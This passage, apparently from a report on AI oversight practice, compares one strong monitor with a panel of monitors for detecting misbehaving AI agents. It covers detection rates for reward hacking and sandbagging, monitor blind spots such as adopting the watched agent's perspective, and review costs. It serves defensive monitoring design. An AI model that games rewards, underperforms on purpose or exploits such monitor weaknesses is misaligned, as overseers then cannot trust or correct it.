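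None of this is a standard yet. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's help in developing best practice but does not seek to mandate requirements. For now, an operator has to use its own audits to decide how many monitors to run and how much disagreement should trigger a review.

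### One strong monitor or a panel

An operator could avoid much of this work by spending the whole budget on one strong monitor. Jha's panels of skilled monitors detected planted code flaws no better than the best single monitor did, and Kohli's best judge outperformed the majority vote on three of four tests.

Hall and Thompson tested single auditors on transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditor caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. In the 10,000-action example, a monitor with those sandbagging rates would flag 80 of the 100 bad actions and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Reviewers would check 575 actions to find 80 bad ones, almost the same result as the panel's with 580 reviews.

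A single monitor can also improve with more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that letting a weak monitor reason for longer helped it detect misbehaviour by a stronger agent, and that the extra computation helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. Adding four more monitors leaves less money for longer reasoning and follow-up questions.

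Careful reading is expensive. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which left about 1,300 transcripts and a large message board. Repeating that analysis with three different models could have cost over a million dollars.

A second monitor can be useful even if it is weaker, provided it works differently. Anthropic's self-assessment misses some of what the stronger classifier flags, but Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. Relying on a single monitor also exposes the operator to that model's errors. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Letting it reason for longer might not correct that, but a monitor that reads network traffic instead of the transcript wouldn't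 encounter the agent's perspective at all.

A panel doesn't have to be expensive. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared four models' labels with human labels on 100 transcripts, which required 900 yes-or-no judgements about types of failure.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | $0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6% | $3.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | $4.89 |

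GPT-5.4 cost almost 29 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 and made two more correct judgements out of 900. These were ordinary failures on benchmark questions, and the accuracy gap could be much larger for misbehaviour that an agent tries to hide. But an operator that sees similar results on its own labelled cases could run a cheap monitor on everything and spend the savings on a second source of evidence.

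The choice therefore depends on what the next monitor adds to the best one. Suppose the best monitor misses 20 bad actions, and a second monitor that reads different records would catch 5 of them while flagging 50 more harmless actions. That adds 55 reviews, or 11 for each extra bad action caught. For comparison, the operator can lower the first monitor's threshold until it flags 55 more actions, and count how many of those are bad. If the lower threshold finds fewer than 5, the second monitor is the better use of the reviews, although the operator still has to decide whether it is worth its running cost. If the lower threshold finds more than 5, one strong monitor is enough for the kinds of misbehaviour in the test.
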